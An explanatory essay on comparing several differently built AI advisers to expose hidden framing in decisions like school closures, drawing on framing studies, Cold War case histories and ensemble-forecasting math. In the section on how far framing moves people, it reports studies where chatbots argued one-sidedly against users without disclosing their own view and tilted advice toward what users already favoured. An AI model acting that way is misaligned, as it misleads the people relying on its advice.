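# Running different AI models side by side to expose hidden framing in high-stakes decisions

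## How an AI model can set the terms of a decision

Governments, hospitals and companies increasingly ask AI systems for advice before making major decisions. The advice is usually a recommendation, such as closing schools, starting a treatment or delaying a merger. Each recommendation depends on earlier choices about what the problem is, which options to consider and what to measure, and those choices are much easier to overlook than the recommendation itself. One proposed safeguard is to put the same decision separately to several AI models that work in different ways and compare the results. Companies already sell tools that send one question to several chatbots at once. People disagree about whether those making high-stakes decisions should work like this and, if so, what they should do when the models' answers differ.

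### One outbreak, three advisers

A hypothetical health ministry must decide whether to close schools during an outbreak and can ask three AI advisers. Adviser A simulates how infection spreads. Adviser B runs an economic model of lost schooling and lost wages. Adviser C works from the record of past closures and what followed them. Adviser A has real counterparts.

In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) proposes public-health measures for each region. These can include school policy. A separate model, trained on epidemic data, predicts how the outbreak would develop under those measures, and the language model revises its proposal in response. The system tracks infections, hospitalisations, deaths, vaccination, testing and disease severity over time, but not lost lessons or lost wages.

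Other systems of this type treat schools in much the same way. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), a school is a place where people have contacts, and school policy is a four-step scale from no measures to closing schools at every level. The options are narrower in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026), where a language model plays the mayor of a city of one million and each week sets a single shutdown level between 0% and 100%. The model is instructed to balance public health and the economy, but it cannot close the bars and leave the schools open. In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026), the policies apply to travel between regions.

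Adviser B represents a school as a place that teaches children and frees their parents to work. It can estimate how a lost term affects later earnings. It does not model infections unless someone enters a figure from another source, so it leaves out any wages that a closure might save by shortening the outbreak.

Adviser C can report what happened when other governments closed their schools, but it only has data on what those governments chose to measure, and none on options that nobody has tried. Memon and colleagues note that the effects of past interventions are hard to estimate when several policies overlap and when outcomes arrive late. If a government closed schools and restaurants in the same week, its record is little help in estimating the effect of closing schools alone.

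All three models may miss some effects of a decision. For example, closing schools keeps some nurses at home with their children, which leaves their shifts empty. A counts patients, B counts the nurses' lost pay, and C includes the empty shifts only if somebody wrote them down.

### Frame, ontology and framing capture

A *frame* is the choice of problem, options, categories and measures that comes before any answer. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, used "decision frame" for a person's conception of the available acts, their outcomes and the probabilities that link them. Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, use a narrower sense, in which a frame is the hypothesis that organises someone's observations, such as a dermatologist's idea that a dark, irregular mark is a melanoma.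 They criticise existing decision aids for fixing on one frame and often overlooking the alternatives, a criticism that also applies to frames in the wider sense.

In philosophy, *ontology* is the study of what exists. Computer scientists borrowed the word for the vocabulary in which a system represents its knowledge. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) quotes the working assumption of Gruber, who popularised the term in AI, that "what exists is that which can be represented". A model's ontology is therefore the list of things and relations it can represent, and its answers cannot include anything outside that list.

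For the three advisers, that list is short enough to print. A general chatbot is a harder case because it can put almost anything into words, including lost schooling. When it omits a consideration it could have raised, the cause is mostly how it framed the decision. Haghighi and colleagues found something similar when they questioned four chatbots. The answers included little of the variety in ideas about what exists, even where the training data contained it.

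*Framing capture* (a convenient name, not an established term) occurs when a decision follows one model's frame and nobody involved notices that another was possible. If a minister knows that adviser A leaves out schooling, but closes the schools anyway because the hospitals are full, that is not a case of framing capture.

### Why fact-checking misses an omission

Suppose adviser A predicts that a closure will keep hospitals below capacity, and they overflow. That is a wrong answer within a frame. Hospital counts will expose the error, and a second epidemiologist might have caught it earlier. If the forecast is instead exactly right, the advice still leaves out lost schooling, though no sentence in it is false. A fact-checker would miss this omission because fact-checkers only test the statements someone has made.

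Checking an analysis for errors can also miss misleading emphasis. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 162 people who reported medical training answered medical licensing questions, read an AI-written analysis, and could then revise their answers. Overall accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.81% of cases people swapped a right answer for a wrong one, sometimes after reading an analysis that had reached the right answer. One participant abandoned a correct answer about earwax because the analysis raised the possibility of hearing loss that the patient had not noticed. That remark was hedged and contained no error to correct. The study cannot separate the effect of wording from other reasons for switching, and the low starting accuracy suggests that many participants were some way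 from being practising doctors.

*Accountability for large language models in health care* raises a related worry about consent to treatment. A language model that arranges the information for a patient determines what looks relevant, a choice a clinician would normally have to answer for.

### How far framing moves people

The best-known demonstration of framing also concerns an epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman told 152 people that a disease was expected to kill 600, and offered two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72%. Another 155 people read the same story with the outcomes worded as deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance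 that all 600 would. These outcomes were the same as in the first version, but only 22% chose the certain programme. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among physicians and university faculty.

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites later work by Mandel that challenges this finding. In that work, the effect largely disappears after accounting for how people read the numbers, such as whether they take "200 people will be saved" to mean exactly 200 or at least 200.

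Even taken at face value, the disease problem is a mild case, since both groups had the same options and the same outcomes. Neither group could ask for a third programme or about anything other than deaths. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to what an adviser does when it divides up a problem. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices to make together: a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which leaves a person $10 better off at the same odds. When the researchers showed 86 other people the combined figures for each pair, all of them chose the better one. A ministry that decides on school closures and workplace closures separately also risks choosing a worse combination.

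AI-written text shifts judgements too, by smaller amounts. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike and a 1968 student protest, either in Wikipedia's words or in a summary by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The summaries were factually accurate, and in the default condition nobody had told the model to take a side. On a five-point scale from conservative to liberal, opinions on related issues averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the default AI summary. The effect was small (0.14 standard deviations), and the study covered only one model and two events.

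For the ministry, the more telling experiment may be the one in which the AI gave no recommendation. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner does not want to live. Some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend an action or advocate any value. Others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Those who had the conversation then gave more weight to personal interests, relative to obligations to others, than those who read the list, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had nearly disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI.

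*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect, with people 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the rates were 84% for the summary and 52% for the review, the study had 70 participants, and the researchers had picked examples in which the summary changed the tone drastically. Three of the six models tested were small. The result shows what a badly slanted summary can do, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a typical one.

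Several recent experiments found that AI barely changed people's final choices. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational and more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers rated an essay about a controversial campus speaker 6.46 out of 7 for balance, but only 4.46 after it had passed between AI models. Safety concerns were more prominent in the second version, but support for hosting the speaker did not change. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports the result of a field experiment.

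These results show fairly clearly that AI framing can change what people pay attention to, but it is much less clear how often it changes what they do. None of the experiments gave officials a decision with an option missing, which is the case that matters most to the ministry. The effect could be larger in that case, because nobody can weigh an option they have not thought of, or smaller, because ministries have staff, critics and time that could help them notice the missing option.

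The evidence is stronger that this influence goes undisclosed. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) first had six models pick a side on 220 contested questions, then asked the same questions while posing as a user who leaned one way or the other. When the user leaned against the model's pick, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not mention that the model held a view.

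The frame can also come from the person asking. A ministry that asks how quickly it should close the schools, for example, has supplied much of the frame by assuming that they should close. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, found that the AI framed its advice in favour of what participants were already inclined to do. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose a safe option more often when the text described lives saved than when it described lives lost, and extra background information did not remove the gap in most of them. The same paper cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are largely unaffected by this framing.

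### Which differences between models count

A second model can reveal what the first left out only if the two differ in a way that affects how they frame the decision. The table ranks the possible differences from shallow to deep. As a rough test, a difference is deeper the harder it is to remove with an instruction. For example, a user can tell a chatbot to consider lost schooling, but a simulation with no variable for lost schooling can't estimate it, whatever the instruction.

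| What differs | In the school-closure case | Structurally different? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The ministry runs the same chatbot twice | No |
| Prompt or persona | It tells the chatbot to answer as an economist | No |
| Vendor | It asks another company's chatbot | No |
| Training data | The other chatbot learned from different text | Only if this brings in different evidence |
| Evidence supplied | One adviser gets hospital data, another gets school attendance records | Yes |
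| Method | One simulates the outbreak, another estimates from past closures | Yes |
| Ontology | One contains infections but no lessons, another lessons but no infections | Yes |

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ. This randomness had little effect on the contested questions Pradhan and colleagues used, where a model split evenly between the two sides across six runs in only 13 of 1,320 cases. Changing the prompt can also have less effect than expected. Haghighi and colleagues asked an OpenAI model for a picture of a tree, then told it that the user came from Iran, then asked in Persian. The trees all had a symmetrical crown on an isolated trunk, with no visible roots.

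Different vendors' models handle opinion differently. On public policy, three of the six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested sided with the user, one argued for its own position and two mostly declined to reach a verdict. But in an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots from three vendors all shifted people's priorities in the same direction. In *EpiWorld*, Memon and colleagues ran their system with six language models in turn, but all six used the same epidemic model, so a ministry that consulted every version would still get no estimate of lost lessons.

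Training data can affect both a model's outlook and the evidence it draws on. Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*, trace an AI assistant's outlook to its training text and the developer's later adjustments. They point out that the outlook may be unknown to the firm that uses the assistant and even to the developer. A buyer can hardly count on a difference in outlook that nobody has examined. By contrast, a model trained only on records of past closures brings evidence that a general chatbot may lack.

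*Structurally different* models therefore differ in evidence, method or ontology, not only in name, vendor or prompt wording. This ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement, and it has exceptions. For example, telling a chatbot to answer as an economist may bring up lost wages faster than buying a second chatbot would.

### Four answers to the ministry's problem

People who accept that a model can set the terms of a decision still disagree about what the ministry should do:

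- Keep the answers apart, so that the minister can see that A, B and C disagree about what matters as well as about what will happen.
- Combine the answers into one forecast, because the errors of several models tend to cancel out.
- Question one strong model closely, because a model that can discuss infections, schooling and past closures can supply the rival frames itself.
- Issue one accountable assessment, in which a named body weighs all the evidence and answers for the result.

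Keeping the models' answers separate and combining them both depend on the models being wrong in different ways, since three models with the same blind spot are little better than one. The two approaches differ on whether the minister needs to see disagreement or whether it is noise to average away. Combining answers also requires a common measure. Hospital admissions and lost wages can't be averaged until somebody decides how to weigh one against the other. The case for a single strong model depends on whether good questions can draw out frames that the model would not offer unprompted, given that AI advisers may simply accept the question as posed. Advocates of one accountable assessment worry more about the minister than about the models, because someone with three answers can adopt whichever supports what they already wanted. It is an open question whether any rule can prevent that without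 hiding the disagreement again.

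## The case for keeping the models' answers apart

The argument for keeping the answers apart is that an assumption in one model is hard to notice until another competent model leaves it out. Suppose an outbreak simulation predicts whether closing schools will keep admissions below hospital capacity. It treats that capacity as fixed, which doesn't look odd in its report. An economic model estimates which parents will have to stay at home, and its breakdown by occupation includes a few thousand nurses. An official who reads both reports can see that the simulation's capacity figure is probably too high, even though neither report contains that conclusion.

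The ministry should also ask A to list its assumptions. But any model leaves out almost everything, including the weather and school meals, so A could never list every omission. B's report narrows the search for omissions that matter, because whoever built B judged that parents' jobs were worth modelling.

Extra detail can make an omission more misleading. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, gives an example from population biology. The statement that plants need nutrients is general and realistic. A model that names only zinc and magnesium is more detailed but less realistic, because it implies that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium matter less. A long, specific AI report on school closures can mislead in the same way.

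### How to run the comparison

A comparison built on this idea has four steps:

1. The ministry writes one brief for all three advisers and words it as an open question, such as "What should we do about schools during this outbreak?"
2. Each adviser works alone. If B sees A's draft first, it may just add wages to A's list of options, and the ministry loses a separate account of the problem.
3. Officials compare the problem statements and the lists of options before they read any recommendation. Three advisers can recommend closure for unrelated reasons, and a reader who already knows that they agree has little incentive to look further.
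4. For each difference, officials write down the assumption that accounts for it.

Suppose A's options run from fully open to fully closed. B adds closure with emergency childcare for hospital staff. C, which works from past closures, adds an early school holiday because a neighbouring country once tried it. A lacks the childcare option because it has no variable for parents' jobs. The ministry can partly make up for this by lowering A's capacity figure and rerunning the simulation.

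If A and C disagree about how far a closure reduces infections, better evidence may settle the matter. But if A ranks the options by deaths and B ranks them by lifetime earnings, the minister has to choose which measure to use, because evidence won't resolve that disagreement.

### Three explanations of one blockade

The classic demonstration comes from political science. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) explains that decision three times, using a different model of government each time. By "model" Allison meant the assumptions an analyst brings to a problem, not a computer program. He argued that one set of assumptions was so common that people rarely recognised it as a model.

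| Model | What it asks | Its explanation of the blockade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Rational policy | What goal made this a reasonable choice for the nation? | A blockade showed resolve and left Moscow room to retreat | Treats a government as one person |
| II. Organisational process | Which organisations produced this, and through what routines? | The Air Force's planning left no limited air strike to choose | Treats the leaders as one group |
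| III. Bureaucratic politics | Who bargained with whom, and who prevailed? | The advisers Kennedy trusted most united behind a blockade | Relies on participants' memories, because documents rarely record the bargaining |

In the Model I account, President Kennedy's committee weighed six courses: doing nothing, diplomacy, a secret approach to Castro, invasion, an air strike on the missile sites and a blockade. Most members, including Kennedy, at first liked the idea of a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. They gave it up partly because an unannounced attack reminded them of Pearl Harbor, and partly because the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile. Model I treats the Air Force's estimate as a fact the committee took into account.

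An analyst using Model II asks where the estimate came from. According to Allison, the Air Force already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, and the strike it prepared covered airports, storage depots and artillery as well as missile sites, and could require 500 sorties. During the first week, Air Force planners ruled out the smaller, surgical strike without examining it in detail, because the missiles were classed as "mobile". In the second week, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days, and the surgical strike went back on the list of options. By then the blockade was under way. The ministry faces a similar danger, since an option disappeared before the decision and the standard account gave nobody a reason to ask why.

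Model III helps explain why nobody challenged the Air Force's estimate in time. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the president's brother Robert Kennedy and presidential aide Theodore Sorensen all opposed the strike, and the estimate suited their case. Models I and III also differ on whether doing nothing was a real option. McNamara had argued at first that the missiles made little strategic difference, and under Model I that makes doing nothing defensible. But President Kennedy had publicly denied that there were offensive missiles in Cuba and had promised to act if any appeared, so Allison argues that doing nothing was irrelevant to the president's problem.

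The models can also lead to different predictions. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the American fleet commander received a series of warnings. An analyst using Model I would have expected him to move the fleet out of the harbour and send aircraft on patrol. Model II suggests that the Navy would do on 7 December much what it had done the day before, which is what happened.

*Rethinking Allison's Models* credits Allison with making explicit the explanations that earlier studies had left implicit. Bernstein is more critical in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, his review of the 1999 edition of the book that followed Allison's paper. He contends that the book fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the original conceptual problems unsolved. Even if he is right, a model that explains an event badly can still prompt a useful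 question.

The case has two larger limits as evidence for a panel of AI models. First, Allison wrote with hindsight, and Kennedy's committee never had the three accounts. Second, he wrote all three himself, which suggests that a capable analyst who sets out to change frames can do so alone. This gives some support to those who would rather question one strong model.

### Eisenhower's three teams

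President Eisenhower had tried something closer to the ministry's panel nine years earlier. His senior officials disagreed about how to deal with the Soviet Union, and in the summer of 1953 he set up Project Solarium to bring them to a common strategy. Three teams of officials, military officers and outside experts worked at the National War College, under cover of a seminar. They received the same background documents and intelligence, but each had a different policy to develop:

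- Team A, led by the diplomat George Kennan, argued for continuing his own policy of containment. It relied on political measures and allies, and it had to avoid raising the risk of war.
- Team B (unrelated to the Team B that reviewed CIA estimates in 1976) argued for drawing a firm line around the Soviet bloc and threatening general war if Moscow crossed it. This policy leaned more on nuclear weapons and less on allies.
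- Team C argued for "roll-back", which meant actively shrinking Soviet power and territory.

Each team also had to assess the weaknesses of its own policy. The teams presented their cases to the National Security Council on 16 July. Eisenhower rejected roll-back, and his conclusions were closest to Team A's. That October, the Council adopted a policy statement, NSC 162/2, that continued containment and stressed alliances (National Security Council, 1953). It also provided for a much larger nuclear arsenal and reflected Eisenhower's worry that military spending would damage the economy.

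Solarium shows that a head of government can hear three full and separate cases before choosing, and can then borrow from more than one. It is weaker evidence that separate cases reveal a hidden frame. Eisenhower had fixed the three policies in advance, and all of them treated Soviet power as the problem to solve. His top advisers also rejected a proposed fourth option, giving Moscow two years to come to terms or face the prospect of general war. The teams could bring out the drawbacks and assumptions of three known policies, but had little freedom to say the question was wrong. The ministry's advisers would have more freedom to do so, provided the brief is open.

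Also, no one can know what Eisenhower would have decided after reading a single report. Controlled trials of structured analysis are a better guide to whether such exercises improve decisions.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Separate answers may also be useful when they agree. Levins argued in 1966 that every model in biology is false in some respect, but that a result is more trustworthy if several models reach it from different false assumptions. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010) quotes him as saying that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Comparing models in this way is called robustness analysis.

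Suppose the ministry has five outbreak simulations. One assumes that people mix at random, another groups them by household, a third by age, and so on. If all five predict that closing schools will delay the peak, the prediction probably doesn't depend on any one assumption about mixing.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to Levins's reliance on agreement among models. As Levins restates their argument, if at least one model in the set is true and every model implies the result, then the result is true. If all the models are false, their agreement does not show that the result is true, and the same holds if nobody knows whether any of them is true. Levins himself had said that all models are partly false, so his method seemed to fall under the case where every model is false. Orzack and Sober also worried that the method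 offered a route to truth without observation.

In his reply, Levins said that they had treated each model as a single claim that is either true or false. He divided it into a core, C, which all the models share, and a variable part, V, which differs from one to the next. If C together with V₁ implies the result R, and so does C together with V₂, and so on, then:

(C and V₁) or (C and V₂) or … = C and (V₁ or V₂ or …), which implies R.

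If the variable parts cover every admissible possibility, one of them must hold, so C alone implies R. If they cover a wide range but not all of it, researchers can conclude only that C usually implies R. Researchers use observation to choose the core and the plausible alternatives, and again to test the predictions.

This answers the logical objection, but it establishes less than the slogan about independent lies suggests. It shows that the result follows from the core, but not that the core is true. All five simulations might assume that children stop meeting once their school closes. If the children gather at playgrounds instead, all five could be wrong in the same way, and their agreement would not reveal the error. Plutynski, in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, defends robustness analysis as "if not confirmation, then something near enough". That seems generous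 unless there is separate evidence for the core.

The philosopher William Wimsatt, who developed Levins's idea, warned about this kind of false agreement. One of his examples was a set of evolutionary models that all predicted that natural selection between groups would be a weak force. The biologist Michael Wade had shown in a review that the models shared assumptions unfavourable to this kind of selection.

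The argument therefore needs models whose assumptions differ. Levins asks for variable parts that "differ as widely as possible". An expert can check this in simulations by reading the equations, but nobody can write out the core that chatbots share, which may include large amounts of the same training text. Two chatbots that both recommend closure may have drawn on the same articles. Climate scientists, whose models often share components, have faced a similar problem for years.

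Levins's proof hardly applies to advisers A, B and C, however, because they share so little. Wimsatt's broader version covers independent ways of detecting or measuring the same thing. If A's simulation and C's records both indicate that closures cut infections by about a third, that is useful support, as long as nobody used C's records to set A's parameters.

### Two products called Model Council

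Microsoft and Perplexity, an AI search company, both sell a version of this idea to office workers and consumers. Microsoft's is part of Researcher, a tool that writes research reports from the web and a user's work files. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's company blog, describes how it works. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report on the same question at the same time. A third model, the judge, then summarises where the reports agree, where they diverge, including in framing, and what each one adds. Users keep both full reports, according to Microsoft's support page. Only members of Frontier, the company's early-access programme, can use the feature.

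Perplexity launched its Model Council on 5 February 2026, as AlgeriaTech reported. It sends a question to three models, which at launch were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. According to the technology news site CIOL, a separate synthesiser model reviews the three responses, resolves conflicts where it can and produces one answer that shows where they agree and disagree. A user, lucijatomsic, writes in *Perplexity Just Automated Model Testing* that the original answers also stay visible. At launch, only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use it.

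Both products get the second step right, since the models work separately. But the models differ mostly in vendor, which is a shallow difference, and each receives the question as the user framed it. A ministry that asks how soon to close the schools will get two or three answers about timing. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* treats a finding that both models reach independently as a stronger signal than a finding from one, but Levins made that argument only for models with different assumptions.

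Microsoft released another feature, Critique, alongside Council. In Critique, one model drafts a report and another reviews and improves it, so the user sees a single text rather than separate answers. Critique is the default when Researcher chooses the mode automatically. On DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks, it scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Its largest gain over Researcher using a single model was in breadth and depth of analysis (3.33 points). Microsoft's announcement gives no score for Council.

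The Critique result is some evidence against keeping answers apart, because it suggests that a reviewer can fill gaps in a draft without writing a rival report. But DRACO grades answers against a rubric that sets out in advance what a good answer to each task should cover, so it can't test whether a second report would have changed the question.

### Does a summary restore the single frame?

A minister is unlikely to read three full reports. She will read a summary, and one model will have selected which disagreements to include. The ministry is then relying on a single model's framing again, but may feel safer than before because all three models' answers appear to support it.

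*Lost Before Translation* offers some evidence for this worry, since its essay struck readers as less balanced after it had passed between AI models. A summary can also make a disagreement look like agreement. In October 1962 Kennedy's committee and the Air Force both talked about an "air strike", but many on the committee meant a raid on the missile sites, while the Air Force was planning a much larger attack. Allison reports that the Air Force's figures repeatedly bewildered committee members. A summary saying that both sides were considering an air strike would have been accurate but would have hidden this difference. Human staff can make the same mistake. Allison remarks that those who choose what information reaches their boss rarely see the boss's problem.

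The objection is strongest when the summariser also settles the disagreements, as Perplexity's does where it can. If A recommends closure and B recommends keeping schools open, a single answer that proposes partial closure may hide that they were counting different things. Microsoft's summary leaves the two reports intact, which makes the difference easier to notice. One aide who reads both and speaks up is enough to prevent framing capture, but if nobody reads them, the second report adds little protection.

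Summaries are also easier to check than advice. An official can mark every problem statement and option in the full reports and see whether the summary includes them. The official can't check a single adviser's report this way, because no list exists of the frames it might have used.

Solarium offers a further safeguard. According to the minutes in Foreign Relations of the United States, the published record of American diplomacy, the National Security Council told its staff to summarise the three presentations in consultation with members of each team. Lay (1953) records in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* that representatives of the teams had agreed to the summaries before the council's next discussion. A ministry could copy this by sending the draft summary back to each model and asking what is missing. The check would be weaker than Eisenhower's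 because AI models often go along with what a user shows them, whereas Kennan had his own policy to defend.

Another possibility is to do without a summariser. *AI-Spectra* (Eerlings, Vanbrabant and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that draws each model as a cartoon robot and stacks the robots in bars by answer. The robots' features show how the models differ in design and training, so a user can see which kinds of model dissent. The designers wanted to avoid overloading people with several separate results. They tested the dashboard on models that recognise handwritten digits, a task with only ten possible answers.

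School policy has no such fixed list. Before anyone could draw the bars, somebody would have to decide whether B's closure with emergency childcare counts as the same answer as A's closure. That decision is a choice of categories, and the minister can question it only if the original reports are still available and someone on her staff has read them.

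## The case for combining the answers into one forecast

If three models give different probabilities that a hospital will run out of beds, a forecaster would average them, so that the models' errors partly cancel out, and give the minister that one number instead of three reports or a summary. An average is also easier to audit than a summary, because anyone who has the three probabilities can recompute it.

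### Why an average beats its typical member

Suppose the three models answer 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Forecasters often score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of these squared errors over many questions is the *Brier score*. A lower score is better, and someone who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

In 1994 Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between the error of an average and the errors of its members. Call the outcome y, each forecast pᵢ and the mean forecast m. For each forecast:

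(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − m)² + 2(pᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Averaging over the forecasts removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives:

(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

The error of the average forecast equals the average error of the individual forecasts minus their spread. If a hospital runs out of beds, the three errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The forecasts lie 0.3, 0 and 0.3 from their mean of 0.5, so the spread is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.06. The average forecast therefore has an error of 0.31 − 0.06 = 0.25. Since the spread can't be negative, a plain average never does worse than the individual forecasts do on average.

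The combined forecast can do much worse than the best single model. The model that answered 0.8 had an error of only 0.04. But if the hospital had coped, the same model would have had the largest error of the three, 0.64, and the ministry can't know beforehand whether the hospital will cope.

The spread can also be measured before the outcome is known. The error of the combined forecast can't be negative, so the models' average error must be at least as large as the spread. Wide disagreement therefore shows that some of the models are badly wrong. Close agreement shows much less, because the models may all be making the same mistake.

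More spread doesn't necessarily make the average more accurate. If all three models had answered 0.5, the spread would have been zero and the average error 0.25, but the error of the average would still have been 0.25. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, warns that the identity can't show that a more diverse crowd is more accurate, because changing the spread also changes something else in the equation. He looks instead at whether the members' errors are correlated across many questions.

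### How many independent models a panel is worth

Suppose a panel has k models whose errors average zero, each with variance σ², and any two of which have errors with correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

variance of the average = σ²[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

An average of n fully independent models would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

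n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The result comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). The denominator equals kr + (1 − r), which is never smaller than kr, so with any positive correlation the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many models the ministry adds.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 3 models | 10 models | 28 models | Ceiling (1/r) |
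|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 28 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called the result surprising, because an extra expert who is correlated with the others usually adds very little. Human experts' estimates can be highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These correlations between estimates may overstate how correlated the errors were, because good forecasters also agree when they are right. For AI models, the value of the approach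 depends on how strongly their errors are correlated, which researchers have measured directly.

The formula also assumes that the models share no bias. Averaging a thousand simulations doesn't remove a mistake they all share, such as ignoring the playgrounds.

### The pandemic ensemble that barely beat its best member

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combined forecasts from dozens of models. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) examined why the combined forecast was not much better than the best individual model. They measured error relative to a naive forecast that repeats the latest observation, so a score of 1 means no improvement. Between April 2020 and November 2021, the median of 28 models scored 0.87, the best scored 0.67 and the combined forecast scored 0.66. The CDC's combined influenza forecast ranked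 second in 2021 and fifth out of 17 in 2022.

Dudley and Eisenberg then compared the errors of a subset of the COVID-19 models. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60, and it rose to 0.82 within the three groups into which they sorted the models. They attribute this to the way researchers build and select models. Each team tries to make its own forecast as accurate as possible, and most teams used the same counts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths. Only a few added other evidence, such as wastewater samples or data on people's movements.

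They also calculate that 28 models with uncorrelated errors, each only 5% better than the naive forecast, would together have scored 0.03. This is too optimistic, because it divides the error by 28. Averaging the models divides the variance by 28, but it divides the typical error only by the square root of 28, which gives a score of about 0.18. With realistic inputs, the median model's 0.87 and a correlation of 0.6, the corrected calculation gives about 0.68, close to the ensemble's actual 0.66. That match is partly luck, because the accuracy scores come from forecasts of deaths and the correlations from forecasts of cases.

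The result is less damaging to pooling than it looks. The ensemble gave the CDC slightly better accuracy than the best model, and nobody knew in April 2020 which model that would be. An agency that had picked a typical model would have scored 0.87.

### Giving more weight to independent models

A plain average gives too much weight to models that are near-copies of each other. Suppose two outbreak simulations always make identical errors, and a third model is just as accurate but makes unrelated ones. With equal weights, the two simulations get two-thirds of the total weight, and the error variance of the average is 5/9 of a single model's. Giving the two simulations a quarter each and the third model a half lowers it to 1/2. Krogh and Vedelsby show that the best weight for a model can even be zero, if it is inaccurate enough or too closely correlated with the rest.

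Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) explain their results the same way in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They had five models answer 113 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, such as whether the messaging company Discord would announce plans to sell shares before July 2025. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting. The researchers then scored all 101 possible teams that made five forecasts per question, with no more than three from any one model.

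The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. The researchers then excluded each of the four models in turn and found the best combination without it. Excluding Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6, and excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others'.

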